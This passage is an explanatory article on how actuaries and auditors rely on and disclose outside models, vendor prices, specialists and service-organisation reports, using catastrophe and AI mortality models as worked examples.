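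The 2000 version of the standard included comparison with another model, but the Actuarial Standards Board left it out of both the 2013 and 2020 versions of its *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38*. Barnett (2021), writing for the insurer State Farm, asked the board to put it back. He explained that many organisations do much of their validation by comparing models, although licence fees and limited resources sometimes prevent it. The board agreed in part and restored the comparison, but the current standard mentions only alternative models, while the 2000 version referred to "alternate models or methods".

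Comparing models is most informative when they disagree. If one vendor estimates $1,300 for a house and another estimates $2,200, at least one is wrong, and the actuary can ask both vendors why their estimates differ. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right than it looks, because both vendors may have used the same storm records and published research. The draft revision of ASOP No. 39, whose comment period closed in July 2026, would have actuaries consider reviewing the results of more than one model.

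### Why history is a weak test

Checking a model against history works badly for rare events. Suppose a vendor puts the yearly chance of a severe storm at 1%, and the true figure is 2%. The chance of going thirty years without such a storm is 74% at the vendor's figure (0.99³⁰) and 55% at the true one (0.98³⁰).

A clean record is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely under the vendor's figure as under the true one. An actuary who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now be about 58% confident in the vendor's figure, which is wrong. If that storm accounts for most of the insurer's expected losses, the price could be too low by almost half.

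Waiting for more data doesn't help much. A storm-free record would have to last about 295 years to be twenty times as likely under a 1% annual chance of a storm as under a 2% chance. A storm during the thirty years would not show which rate is correct either, because the chance of at least one is 26% at the lower rate and 45% at the higher.

Actuaries can get stronger evidence by looking at many places together. Suppose storms strike fifty stretches of coast independently. If each stretch has a 1% chance of a severe strike every year, there would be about 15 strikes over thirty years, compared with about 30 if the chance is 2%. Luck would rarely explain a gap that large. In practice the evidence is weaker, because one hurricane can hit several stretches and some decades are stormier than others. A model could also predict the total correctly but misplace the storms.

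Damage formulas are easier to test than storm frequencies. A single hurricane can produce thousands of claims from houses of different types, and engineers can compare the damage with the wind speeds. This may be why a vendor can make a fairly good estimate of the cost of a storm that has just happened, as AIR did with Andrew, and still be badly wrong about how often to expect another.

The draft revision of ASOP No. 39 permits an actuary to use past claims, capped at a chosen level, for the basic part of the price and a catastrophe model for losses above the cap. There is a lot of claims data for the basic part, but actuaries can hardly test the model's estimates of losses above the cap against past claims.

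### When the vendor changes the model

In 2011 RMS released version 11 of its hurricane model. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the new version increased projected losses in inland areas, including inland Florida, and slightly reduced them on the coast. The revisions indicated that some areas needed sizable rate changes. The chief executive of AIR, a competitor of RMS, wondered why the changes had caused so much concern.

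Revising one assumption can change a model's results substantially. If a new version raises the annual chance of the severe storm at the invented house from 0.5% to 1%, the insurer's expected loss rises by 69%, from $1,300 to $2,200. The insurer's records could hardly show which version was better, because thirty years without a severe storm would have a probability of 86% under the old version and 74% under the new one.

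A large revision may mean that the vendor has learned something, but it also means that an actuary who relied on the old version may have been far off despite following every rule. In 2006 the board's reviewers thought it appropriate for the draft to refer to a model's version number, since revisions could significantly affect how actuaries used the model, but they dropped the reference when they rewrote the section. The current standard does not explicitly require actuaries to repeat the checks for each version, though it would be hard to validate this year's output with last year's model.

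### Does the standard favour black boxes?

Some actuaries doubted that complicated models deserved this much deference. In *Comments on Exposure Draft for ASOP No. 38*, Hagstrom (2013), an actuary at the consulting firm Milliman, accepted the existing guidance for hurricanes and earthquakes, where regulators want a definite answer and physical laws limit what can happen. But the 2013 draft extended that guidance to all catastrophe models, which Hagstrom thought would push actuaries towards vendors' "black box" products and away from simpler models of their own.

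The 2000 standard applied only after an actuary had chosen a model outside their expertise. Under the 2013 draft, every actuary using a catastrophe model would have had to consider the experts behind it, their reviews and any certification. A simple model that an actuary had built from past losses might have none of these. Hagstrom called the draft a restraint of trade.

He also argued that expertise means less when people cause the catastrophe. Terrorists can change their plans in response to experts' predictions, so a detailed terrorism model may contain a long chain of guesses about human behaviour. An actuary's simpler model would also contain guesses, but a client could see and replace them. Some clients, such as company managers and investors, may prefer a range of results they can follow to a single estimate they can't.

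Hagstrom's argument is much stronger for terrorism than for hurricanes. Simple methods based on past losses failed in 1992, although he wanted actuaries to add explicit allowances for rare events. The Actuary similarly distinguishes disasters that follow physical laws from those that depend on how people think.

A group of commentators on the earlier attempt to revise the standard had also complained that reviewing a terrorism model would be onerous. The board replied in 2006 that it had written the draft for exactly this type of model. It added that people had once said the same about hurricane models, and that actuaries had since come to understand those better, partly because vendors had provided more explanation. This reasonably answers the complaint about effort, but not Hagstrom's point that terrorism may have no stable pattern to understand.

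When the board published the 2021 standard, it replied to four letters on the 2020 draft, but its replies did not address the black-box objection. The final wording partly addresses it. The questions about expertise now apply to "a catastrophe model developed by experts", which leaves more room for an actuary's own model, and a simple model can be the alternative in a comparison. But the standard still covers terrorism and pandemics.

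### The Florida Commission

Most actuaries cannot inspect a vendor's code, and most vendors would not want thousands of actuaries inspecting it. Florida has a small group inspect hurricane models on everyone's behalf. The state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995. Its twelve members include university experts in meteorology, statistics, computer systems, insurance finance and structural engineering, as well as actuaries, state officials, the head of the state-backed insurer and the state's insurance consumer advocate.

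A vendor submits a public document explaining how its model meets the Commission's standards. Specialists working for the Commission then visit the vendor to examine unpublished material, such as code, data and damage formulas. Florida law protects the vendor's trade secrets and allows the Commission to discuss them in closed meetings. Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to Recommend Hurricane Model Evaluation*, a law firm's summary of a meeting about flood models, describes the review as based on the modellers' expertise and credentials and on peer review. The Commission planned to use the same process for flood models. Its first draft of flood standards included required disclosures, forms and on-site audit procedures, according to Colodny Fass' *Draft Florida Flood Loss Modeling Standards Published* (2014).

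Acceptance means that a particular version of a model meets the Commission's standards for projecting insured residential losses in Florida. An insurer can then use that version to support the rates it proposes to the state regulator. Florida law restricts how insurers can adjust an accepted model's results in those filings. ASOP No. 38 leaves adjustments to the actuary's judgement, but the law takes precedence.

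Acceptance gives an actuary a good answer to the question about standards and certification, and it provides some of the independent review that most users could not arrange themselves. It does not show that the model's estimates are correct. The Commission can accept several competing models that give different losses for the same house. Its reviewers can judge whether a vendor's estimate of storm frequency is scientifically reasonable, but they can't confirm it, because the record of severe storms is short. Acceptance also does not cover a property such as a warehouse in Georgia, or errors in an insurer's data, such as wrong addresses.

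Confidential review also requires the public to trust the reviewers. In California, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog (2023) argued that secret models would prevent regulators and the public from checking whether rates were justified, as Proposition 103, a 1988 ballot measure, requires. Consumer Watchdog (2024) later accused the state's insurance department of giving in to vendors' demands for secrecy in its proposed rules on catastrophe models. The group wanted California to build a public wildfire model and pointed to the public hurricane model that Florida launched in 2007. A public model lets outsiders examine its assumptions and gives actuaries something to compare with private models.

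Inspections like Florida's work well when someone at the vendor understands the model. If the vendor used machine learning to relate wind speed to damage and its own staff cannot explain the result, the inspectors also have to rely on testing the output. Confidential inspections of AI developers would have the same limit.

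## When may an auditor rely on a specialist's model, an outside price or another auditor's report?

An insurer's financial statements include an actuary's estimate of its claims, which may rest on a vendor's catastrophe model. They may also include bonds that a data vendor priced and claims that an outside firm processed. The insurer's auditor has to decide whether to accept these figures. The auditor may use evidence from all of these sources, but still needs sufficient appropriate evidence for each material figure, whoever produced it.

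Auditors have less room to depart from their rules than actuaries do. A US actuary who skips a "should" duty can stay within the standards by disclosing it. Under the PCAOB's Rule 3101, disclosure is not enough, and an auditor who skips such a duty must demonstrate that something else they did achieved the standard's objective.

### The company's specialist and the auditor's own

Specialists, whom international standards call "experts", include actuaries, appraisers and petroleum engineers. The PCAOB's staff guidance *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) distinguishes a company's specialist, who helps prepare the financial statements, from an auditor's specialist, who helps examine them. The actuary who sets an insurer's reserves and the one who checks them for the audit firm may have the same qualifications, but different rules apply to their work.

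In the US, Appendix A of the PCAOB's *AS 1105* covers the company's specialist, *AS 1210* covers an outside specialist the audit firm hires, and *AS 1201* covers a specialist on the audit firm's own staff.

| Who employs or hires the specialist | Role | PCAOB standard | International standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Helps prepare the figures | AS 1105, Appendix A | ISA 500 |
| The audit firm, as an employee | Helps audit the figures | AS 1201, Appendix C | ISA 620 |
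| The audit firm, as an outside adviser | Helps audit the figures | AS 1210 | ISA 620 |

In every case the auditor first assesses the specialist. Under international standards, this means considering the specialist's competence, capabilities and objectivity. Competence is the specialist's level of skill, and capability is whether they can use it on this assignment. A leading earthquake engineer who has only two days before the deadline may be competent but not capable. Objectivity concerns bias, conflicts of interest and pressure from others.

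The PCAOB has the auditor consider similar qualities in a company's specialist: professional licences, experience in the type of work, and reputation. The auditor should also assess whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgments, for example through pay or family ties. Company specialists don't have to be independent, and many are employees. The auditor needs stronger evidence when the company has more influence over the specialist.

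An employee of the audit firm must be independent of the audited company, like everyone else on the audit team. The PCAOB treats an outside adviser's objectivity as a matter of degree. If the adviser has a relationship with the company that affects their objectivity, the auditor should either do extra work on the adviser's data, assumptions and methods or hire someone else. If the adviser's objectivity is low, the auditor should evaluate the adviser's work as if the company had hired the adviser. If the adviser lacks sufficient skill, the auditor should not use them.

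Software is not a specialist under these rules, because the definition covers only people and firms. If an appraiser values a building with a vendor's software, the auditor evaluates the software as part of the appraiser's method. The PCAOB treats information technology as a specialised area of auditing, so AS 1210 does not apply to an IT expert who helps with the audit. Someone who tests a company's machine-learning system for the auditor might therefore fall under the ordinary rules for supervising an audit team, unless their expertise counts as statistics or some other field outside auditing.

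### Checking the work without redoing it

After assessing a company's specialist, the auditor should evaluate the data, significant assumptions and methods behind the specialist's work. The PCAOB staff say the auditor need not redo the work or check that it meets every technical standard in the specialist's field. They acknowledge that a specialist's work is often not entirely transparent to the auditor, who may lack both full access to it and the necessary knowledge.

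But the auditor can't simply accept the result. Even an excellent specialist may have received incomplete data or an optimistic assumption from the company.

Suppose an insurer has received $200 million of claims for last year's accidents and hasn't paid any of them yet. Its actuary expects late claims and rising costs to bring the total to 1.5 times that amount:

$200 million × 1.5 = $300 million

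The auditor compares the actuary's data with the insurer's claims records and finds that the file left out one branch, which had $10 million of claims. Correcting the data raises the estimate to $315 million. The auditor also sees that the multiple was between 1.55 and 1.65 in each of the last five years, and asks the actuary why it should now be lower. If the actuary has no good answer, 1.6 may be more reasonable:

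$210 million × 1.6 = $336 million

The insurer's reserve may be $36 million too low, and the auditor has found this out without doing any specialised actuarial work.

Under PCAOB standards, the auditor should test the accuracy and completeness of data that the company produced, and evaluate the relevance and reliability of data from outside the company. The auditor should also take into account whether assumptions that the specialist developed are consistent with relevant information, such as economic conditions, recent experience and what is generally accepted in the specialist's field.

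The actuary may have chosen 1.5 because the insurer's managers said they would settle claims faster next year. The auditor then has to examine management's basis for the assumption. If the assumption depends on the company's plans, *AS 2501*, the PCAOB's standard on accounting estimates, directs the auditor to consider whether the company has carried out similar plans before, what its written plans and budgets contain, and whether it has the resources to carry out the plans.

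The auditor should also evaluate whether the specialist's method is appropriate under the accounting rules, because a method that is sound for another purpose may not be. For example, an actuary might add a safety margin for a regulator, but accounting rules that call for a best estimate may not allow it.

How much evidence the auditor needs depends on the risk of a material error, how much the audit conclusion relies on the specialist, the specialist's ability, and the company's influence over the specialist. In one example from the PCAOB staff, a petroleum engineer estimates an oil company's reserves. The engineer reports to the chief financial officer, and much of the engineer's pay depends on the company's earnings. In another example, an experienced actuary from a highly regarded firm values a pension plan and has no other ties to the company. Both estimates carry a high risk of error,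 but the auditor needs more persuasive evidence for the engineer's estimate because the engineer has more reason to favour the company.

ISA 500 has a similar but shorter rule for a company's expert. To the extent necessary, the auditor must evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, understand the work, and assess whether it is appropriate as evidence. When the auditor uses their own expert, ISA 620 also requires them to evaluate significant assumptions, methods and source data. If that expert's work is inadequate, the auditor must agree on further work with the expert or do additional work themselves.

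### What if the expert's competence or objectivity is in doubt?

In December 2024 the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants approved new rules on using the work of external experts. The rules give accountants a framework for evaluating an expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, and prohibit them from using an expert's work in some circumstances.

The IAASB then amended ISA 620 to work alongside the new code. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains that ISA 620 had only implied that an auditor could not use an expert who lacked the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity. The board's April 2025 draft would have left this to the explanatory material. Several respondents, including an international group of audit regulators, wanted an explicit requirement, partly because some countries do not adopt the ethics code. The board therefore added paragraph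 9A, which prohibits an auditor from using an expert's work after concluding that the expert lacks any of these qualities. All 16 members voted for the amendments. For audits, they apply to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

An auditor may be unable to determine whether an expert is competent or objective, for example because the expert will not disclose their other clients. Paragraph 9A does not seem to cover this, because it applies when the auditor has concluded that the expert falls short. But the explanatory material says that ethical rules may also prohibit using such an expert, and cites the new code as an example. Auditors in countries without such rules may therefore have a little more freedom to use one.

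Neither rule requires an expert to be free of conflicts. Before they decide, auditors can apply safeguards that reduce a threat to objectivity, such as having a second engineer review the work of one who used to advise the company. Some respondents considered this option important for small audit firms and for countries with few experts.

The US rule for outside advisers may be only slightly more permissive in practice. An auditor can still use an adviser with low objectivity, but would have to give the adviser's work the same scrutiny as the work of a company's specialist.

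Paragraph 9A applies to the auditor's own expert. If an auditor doubts a company's specialist, PCAOB staff suggest that the auditor might choose not to use the specialist's work rather than evaluate it further. The auditor then needs evidence from elsewhere, perhaps from their own specialist. If the auditor can't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion, that is a scope limitation, and the auditor may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

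### Outside prices

Banks, insurers and investment funds often buy prices for their bonds and other investments from pricing services, firms that supply the same prices to many subscribers. A company that does so remains responsible for the values in its accounts. PwC explains that US accounting rules permit a company to use outside prices if it has determined that the pricing service follows the fair value standard in developing them. The company therefore needs to understand how the service arrives at its prices before the auditor asks about them.

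Which audit rules apply depends on what the vendor does. The PCAOB has specific rules for services that routinely supply uniform prices. If the vendor instead values one unusual investment at a client's request, the rules on specialists apply. If the vendor runs part of the company's financial reporting system, the rules on service organisations also matter. One firm could do all three for the same client.

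For routine prices, the auditor considers the service's experience with that type of investment, whether its method complies with the accounting rules, and whether the company can influence it. The amount of further work depends on how much trading there is:

- If an identical investment trades in an active market, the risk of error is generally lower, and the auditor can compare the price with the market.
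- If only similar investments trade, the auditor should evaluate how the service chooses them and uses their prices.
- If neither the investment nor anything similar has traded recently, the auditor should evaluate the valuation method and whether the inputs are reasonable.

So the auditor needs to know most about a vendor's method when the market provides the least evidence about its results.

An auditor who has prices from several services may need less detail about each service, but only if the investment or a very similar one has traded recently, several services routinely price that type of investment, their prices are reasonably consistent, and they generally use observable inputs. Two services that agree on the value of an investment that nobody trades do not meet these conditions. They may have made the same guess, much as two catastrophe models can share the same error.

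A broker's quote is generally better evidence when it is timely, binding and free of disclaimers, and comes from an unaffiliated firm that trades that type of investment. A broker who must buy at the quoted price would lose money by setting it too high.

The auditor also has to consider how the price reached them, because the PCAOB generally regards evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable. If the insurer forwards the vendor's prices in a spreadsheet, the auditor should understand where the prices came from and either test whether the insurer changed them or test the insurer's controls over the file.

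### An independent range for a secret model

Suppose the insurer owns a privately placed note that will pay $100 million in three years, with no interest before then. Neither the note nor anything very similar has traded recently. A pricing service values it at $84 million, and the insurer uses that figure in its accounts. The service will not reveal its model or inputs.

Under PCAOB rules, an auditor can test an estimate in three ways, alone or in combination: test the company's process, develop an independent expectation, or look at events after the balance sheet date. The IAASB's *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches* shows the same three options under the international standard. That standard also requires an auditor who is testing a process that involves complex modelling to address whether the company applied its judgments consistently and whether the model's design suits what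 the accounts have to measure.

The vendor's secrecy largely rules out the first approach, because the auditor can't evaluate a valuation method and inputs that nobody will disclose. Knowing which vendor supplied the price doesn't make up for this. The auditor can still try the other two approaches.

To build an independent range, the auditor starts with the interest rate on three-year government bonds. They add the extra return that investors demand on traded bonds from companies with similar credit ratings, and a further amount because the note is hard to sell. The figures here are invented.

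| | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Extra for the risk of default | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Extra because the note is hard to sell | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| **Total** | **7.5%** | **9.0%** |
| **Value of $100 million due in three years** | **$80.5 million** | **$77.2 million** |

The first value, for example, is $100 million ÷ 1.075³ = $80.5 million. The insurer's figure of $84 million is above the whole range. The auditor measures the misstatement from the closest reasonable estimate:

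$84 million − $80.5 million = $3.5 million

Before proposing a correction, the auditor should try to resolve the conflict between the two sources. Although the vendor's inputs are hidden, its price of $84 million implies a return of about 6% a year, only two percentage points above government bonds. The auditor can ask the insurer why investors would accept so little. Perhaps the borrower pledged a building as security and the comparable bonds have none. In that case, the auditor's range is wrong and should move up. If there is no such explanation, the insurer should correct the figure.

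The auditor could remove the conflict by widening the range. If the lower rate were 5.5% instead of 7.5%, the top of the range would be $85.2 million, and the vendor's price would fit. But the standards allow the range to include only reasonable outcomes that the evidence supports. The Malta Institute of Accountants' *ISA 540 Revised auditing accounting estimates and disclosures* (2020) explains that the auditor should obtain evidence that both ends are reasonable. Here that means finding bonds whose prices support a 3% charge for default risk, and others whose prices support 4%.

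Suppose the insurer sells the note at the end of February for $79.6 million. The auditor has to adjust this price for what changed after the year end. If market interest rates rose by half a percentage point, the price would have fallen by about $1.1 million. But the note was two months closer to repayment, which would have raised the price by about the same amount. The sale therefore suggests a year-end value of about $79.6 million, which is inside the auditor's range and well below the vendor's price.

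If the vendor had valued the note at $79 million, the auditor could have accepted the figure without knowing the vendor's formula, but this would support only that one price. When a service uses the same process for a group of similar investments, the auditor can evaluate the process once for all of them. An auditor who can't see the process loses most of this advantage and may have to build ranges for many individual notes.

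### Reports from another auditor

An auditor can sometimes use another auditor's work. Suppose the insurer owns part of a private company and values its stake using that company's financial results. Under Appendix B of AS 1105, the company's audited statements may be sufficient evidence if the other auditor's report is satisfactory for this purpose. The insurer's auditor may ask about the other auditor's reputation and independence, visit them, or review their working papers. If nobody has audited the private company, the PCAOB requires the insurer's auditor to carry out suitable procedures or ask for another auditor to do so.

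A service organisation is an outside firm that handles part of a company's operations, such as processing insurance claims or running payroll, in a way that affects the company's financial statements. One claims processor may serve 200 insurers, and having 200 audit teams test the same systems would be wasteful. The processor can instead hire its own auditor to report on its controls, and share that report with its customers and their auditors.

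ISA 402 covers the customer's auditor, and ISAE 3402 covers the auditor who writes the report. US accountants call the equivalent report a SOC 1 report, short for System and Organization Controls. PCAOB standards refer the customer's auditor to AS 2601. All of these reports come in two types:

- **Type 1** covers the service organisation's description of its controls and whether their design is suitable, on a particular date.
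- **Type 2** also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months or more, and includes the tests and their results.

A type 1 report can help an auditor understand the processor's system, but it provides no evidence that the controls worked. An auditor who wants to rely on the controls needs a type 2 report or other tests of them.

Even with a type 2 report, ISA 402 requires the customer's auditor to be satisfied with the other auditor's competence and independence and with the standards that auditor followed. The customer's auditor also has to consider the period the report covers. If it covers January to September and the insurer's year ends in December, the insurer's auditor may need more evidence for the last three months. A letter from the processor stating that nothing has changed is only the processor's own account.

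The report may also leave out a subcontractor's controls, such as those of a cloud company that stores the processor's data. Auditors call this the carve-out method. Under the inclusive method, the report covers the subcontractor's relevant controls too. If a carved-out subcontractor matters to the insurer's accounts, the insurer's auditor needs separate evidence about it, such as the cloud company's own report.

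Finally, the processor's controls may work only if its customers run certain controls of their own, which the report lists as complementary user entity controls. For example, the processor may assume that each insurer compares the number of claims it sent with the number processed. If the insurer never does this, claims could go missing even though the processor's report is clean. The insurer's auditor therefore has to find out which of these controls matter and whether the insurer has them in place.

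### Why good controls do not make a model accurate

Suppose the service that priced the note at $84 million also provides a clean type 2 report. Only authorised staff can change the service's model, market data arrives complete every day, and a second employee reviews any price that moves by more than 5% in a day. The service's auditor checked a sample of 40 model changes and found that all were properly approved.

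The approved model adds two percentage points for default risk, but investors demand three or four. Even if every control works as described, the price will still be $3.5 million too high. The review of large daily movements wouldn't catch the error, because the price has been too high from the start and never jumps.

The report still gives the insurer's auditor evidence that the service used the approved model with complete data, and that nobody altered the price without permission. It can also make tests on other dates more informative, because the auditor has some assurance about whether and how the model changed in between. The same evidence would help an actuary who has tested a vendor's product once and worries that the vendor has since changed it.

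A pricing service's report would bear more directly on accuracy if it included a control that compares the service's prices with later trades. The service's auditor could then test whether staff made the comparisons and investigated large differences. But the comparisons would leave out investments that never trade, and the insurer's auditor most needs help with those. A report on an AI vendor's controls would have the same weakness if it covered how the vendor manages its model but not how well the model performs the customer's task.

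### What inspectors find

Some auditors do far less than the standards require. The PCAOB staff's 2025 guidance, which draws on inspections of audit firms, describes cases in which the auditor filed the company specialist's report without evaluating it. In others, the auditor ignored public information that conflicted with the specialist's report, or identified a risk in an estimate but did not test it suitably. Some auditors lacked the skill to evaluate an area and didn't bring in a specialist.

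In one of the failures, the auditor tested the financial data that the company gave its specialist and understood the main assumptions and methods, but did not test important non-financial data. The staff's examples include geological data used to estimate oil or mineral reserves, and employee records used to calculate pensions. If a company's records overstate its pensioners' ages by five years, an actuary will expect fewer future payments, and the pension liability will be too low even if every dollar figure in the file is correct.

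The staff do not report how common each failure is, so their list can't show whether auditors are improving. Most of these failures had little to do with secret models. The auditors could have compared a report with the company's public filings, or checked employees' ages, without understanding the specialist's calculations.

The staff also describe good practices. Some firms involve their specialists from the first risk assessment to the final report. Others use a table to compare the company specialist's assumptions and findings with related information elsewhere in the financial statements, which makes contradictions easier to spot.

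### The IAASB's 2026 drafts

On 5 August 2026 the IAASB published drafts of three revised standards: ISA 500 on audit evidence, ISA 330 on responses to risk, and ISA 520 on analytical procedures. The proposals include a revised definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for evaluating its relevance and reliability (IAASB, 2026). FM magazine's *IAASB seeks comments on revised audit evidence standard* (2022) reported on an earlier draft revision of ISA 500.

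The existing ISA 500, in the FRC's UK edition, has the auditor "consider" the relevance and reliability of information, including information from outside sources. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), describes the main proposed changes, under which the auditor would have to "evaluate" relevance and reliability. This is closer to the US rules, which already use "evaluate" for outside data in an accounting estimate.

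The draft lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. The auditor would judge which of them matter for a particular test. For the insurer's $84 million note, accuracy and absence of bias would probably matter most, since nobody doubts that the price came from the vendor.

A new paragraph 13 would require the auditor to obtain evidence about reliability by testing controls that address it or performing other procedures. The guidance would also clarify that information a company "produces" can include outside information that the company has processed or brought into its own systems. An auditor might then have to check the accuracy and completeness of a vendor's prices after the insurer has loaded them, rather than treat them only as outside evidence.

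The requirement to evaluate would not give auditors access to a vendor's model. If the vendor kept its model secret, an auditor could still build an independent range, which would presumably count as one of the "other procedures". Merely noting that the vendor was well known would be harder to defend.

The proposed changes to ISA 330 could affect how much auditors rely on reports about controls. Auditors currently have to perform substantive procedures, which look for errors in the figures themselves, on every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, whatever the risk. The draft would remove this rule. According to the AUASB, tests of controls alone could be enough, but only if the risk is neither significant nor at the higher end of the scale before controls, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. Simple payroll processing might meet these conditions, but a hard-to-value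 note almost certainly would not.

The ISA 330 draft also includes guidance on how emerging technologies may affect whether automated controls operate consistently. Auditors often test an automated control only a few times because an unchanged program treats the same input the same way. That reasoning is weaker for a control that uses a machine-learning model the vendor updates often.

ISA 520 covers analytical procedures, in which the auditor predicts a figure from related information and compares the prediction with the accounts. If the insurer holds $500 million of bonds that pay 5% on average, the auditor would expect interest of $25 million. Under the draft, the prediction would have to be precise enough to detect a misstatement, and the auditor would have to investigate any difference above a set threshold, which could not exceed performance materiality. Auditors set performance materiality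 below overall materiality to allow for errors they haven't found. With a threshold of $1 million, recorded interest of $26.2 million would need an explanation. Because the prediction depends on the 5% figure, the auditor would also have to evaluate that figure's reliability if it came from a vendor.

The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) uses general principles instead of separate requirements for particular technologies, and presents this as the best way to keep the standards relevant while technology changes quickly. An appendix to the ISA 500 draft gives guidance on applying its requirements when auditors use technological tools.

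In *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) expects clearer judgments about evidence, but warns that auditors may need to do more to establish how reliable information is and to document their decisions. It adds that the costs may be proportionately higher for smaller firms.

The consultation closes on 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2027 for the final standards, and the IAASB proposes to allow at least 18 months between approval and the date they take effect. If it keeps to that schedule, the new rules will probably first apply to calendar-year audits for 2030.

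## What must be disclosed, and who stays responsible?

An auditor who uses a vendor's price is still responsible for the whole audit opinion. But a US actuary can leave part of the responsibility with someone else by saying so in the report, under conditions set out in the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010), in effect since May 2011.

### What the signer answers for

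Under section 3.4.3 of ASOP No. 41, an actuary who issues a communication assumes responsibility for it, except to the extent that they disclaim it by stating reliance on other sources. "Reliance" here means using a source without assuming responsibility for it, so an actuary who writes "I relied on the vendor's data" is disclaiming responsibility for the data as well as saying where it came from. The actuary should also define the extent of the reliance, for example by saying whether they checked the data for reasonableness.

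Section 3.4.4 applies the same idea to assumptions and methods. The actuary should identify who is responsible for each material assumption and method. An actuary who doesn't do so in the report has accepted responsibility, even for a figure that came from a vendor. Naming the actuary's firm in the report doesn't change this.

The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD), which considers complaints against US actuaries, says that actuaries take full overall responsibility for the work they sign, but accepts that they can rely on others if they disclose this properly. These positions are consistent if the actuary always answers for the decision to use a vendor's figure and can disclaim only the figure itself. These are rules of professional conduct, and a court deciding who should pay for a loss would apply its own law.

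### When someone else chose the assumption

Clients often choose assumptions for their actuaries. For example, an employer may choose the interest rate its actuary uses to value pensions for the employer's accounts. What the actuary must disclose then depends on their opinion of the choice.

| The actuary's view of the assumption | What the actuary discloses under ASOP No. 41 |
|---|---|
| It does not conflict significantly with what they consider reasonable | Nothing |
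| It conflicts significantly with what they consider reasonable | The assumption, who set it, why that party set it, and the fact that it conflicts |
| They cannot judge it without substantial work beyond the assignment, or are not qualified to judge it | The assumption, who set it, why that party set it, and which of these reasons applies |

An actuary who judges another party's assumption reasonable and says nothing takes responsibility for it. The standard provides no way to disclaim such an assumption. It is less clear whether the actuary is still responsible after naming the party who chose it and saying nothing more.

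The wording is firmer for bad news than for ignorance. An actuary "must" disclose a significant conflict, but "should" disclose an inability to judge.

These rules cover only assumptions that another party selected. If an insurer's managers choose a vendor's AI model and give the actuary its output, the rules clearly apply. If the actuary chose the vendor, the actuary has arguably selected the assumption too, and would be responsible for it unless they disclosed the nature, rationale and effect of a deviation from the standards. They would also struggle to explain why the vendor, "rather than the actuary", set the assumption, because the only reason would be the actuary's own preference.

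When the law prescribes an assumption, the actuary instead names the law and the assumption and states that the report complies with the law, whether or not they think the assumption is reasonable.

### What the modelling standards add

The Actuarial Standards Board included a separate list of disclosures in section 4 of ASOP No. 56, for reports that depend on models. Where they apply, the actuary should disclose:

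- the model's intended purpose
- material inconsistencies among the assumptions, and any known reasons for them
- materially unreasonable output that results from combining assumptions
- material limitations and known weaknesses
- the extent of reliance on models that others developed, and on experts

This list can apply even when ASOP No. 41 requires no disclosure. Under ASOP No. 41, an actuary who is content with a vendor's mortality rate does not have to mention it. But under ASOP No. 56, they should still disclose the extent of their reliance on the vendor's model if they had only limited access to it.

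ASOP No. 38 adds a disclosure section for catastrophe models. The model's name and version are among the most useful things to report, because one revision can change an expected loss by more than half. Readers also need to know whether the actuary adjusted the model's results before they can compare the figures with another insurer's.

ASOP No. 56 does not require an actuary to disclose confidential information. If a vendor's contract forbids an insurer to reveal which medical records the vendor's model uses, or how the model performed in tests, the actuary can leave those details out. The exemption applies much less to the actuary's own conclusions, because an actuary can report that a mortality rate looks too low, or that they couldn't judge it, without revealing how the model works.

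### A mortality assumption from an AI model

Suppose a life insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each covered for $200,000. Its managers have licensed an AI model that predicts deaths from medical and prescription records, and they have adopted its prediction of 8 deaths per 1,000 policyholders next year. Nobody, including the vendor, can fully explain the model's predictions. The insurer's actuary uses the rate to estimate next year's claims for the board:

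10,000 × 0.008 × $200,000 = $16 million

The actuary has the vendor run the model on the last three years, when the insurer had about the same number of policyholders, using only information from before each year began. The model predicts 240 deaths in total, and the insurer's records show 246. The rate does not conflict with the actuary's judgement, so ASOP No. 41 requires no disclosure about it. To satisfy ASOP No. 56, the actuary could write:

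> The company's managers took the rate of 8 deaths per 1,000 from a vendor's AI model. I could not examine how the model works. Over the past three years it would have predicted 240 deaths, and there were 246. I consider the rate reasonable and take responsibility for using it.

Now suppose the records show 300 deaths instead of 246, or 10 per 1,000 each year. A prediction of 240 will typically be off by about 15 through chance alone, and this one is off by 60. The actuary now thinks the rate is much too low, but the managers insist on it. Under ASOP No. 41, the actuary could write:

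> This estimate assumes 8 deaths per 1,000, a rate the company's managers took from a vendor's AI model. They set it because company policy gives them that decision. The rate conflicts significantly with what I consider reasonable.

This disclosure contains everything on the ASOP No. 41 list for a conflicting assumption, but a board member can't tell from it whether the estimate is too high or too low. One more sentence, which the list doesn't require, would fix that: "Recent experience suggests about 10 deaths per 1,000, which would raise the estimate from $16 million to $20 million."

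Finally, suppose all 10,000 policyholders are new customers with a heart condition that insurers used to refuse to cover. The insurer has no records for such people, and published mortality tables don't separate them from everyone else. The actuary could write:

> The company's managers took the rate of 8 deaths per 1,000 from a vendor's AI model, because the company has no experience with this group. I am not qualified to judge whether the rate is reasonable for people with this condition. Each additional death per 1,000 would add $2 million to the estimate.

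The last sentence is again optional under the ASOP No. 41 list, and again it may be the most useful one.

The actuary could not see inside the model in any of these situations, but could still judge the rate unless there was nothing to compare it with. Being unable to inspect a model is therefore rarely a good enough reason for an actuary to say they cannot judge the rate. Under ASOP No. 56, an actuary who discloses that they cannot judge it still has to validate the model's output as far as is practical.

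### Can a reader discount the result?

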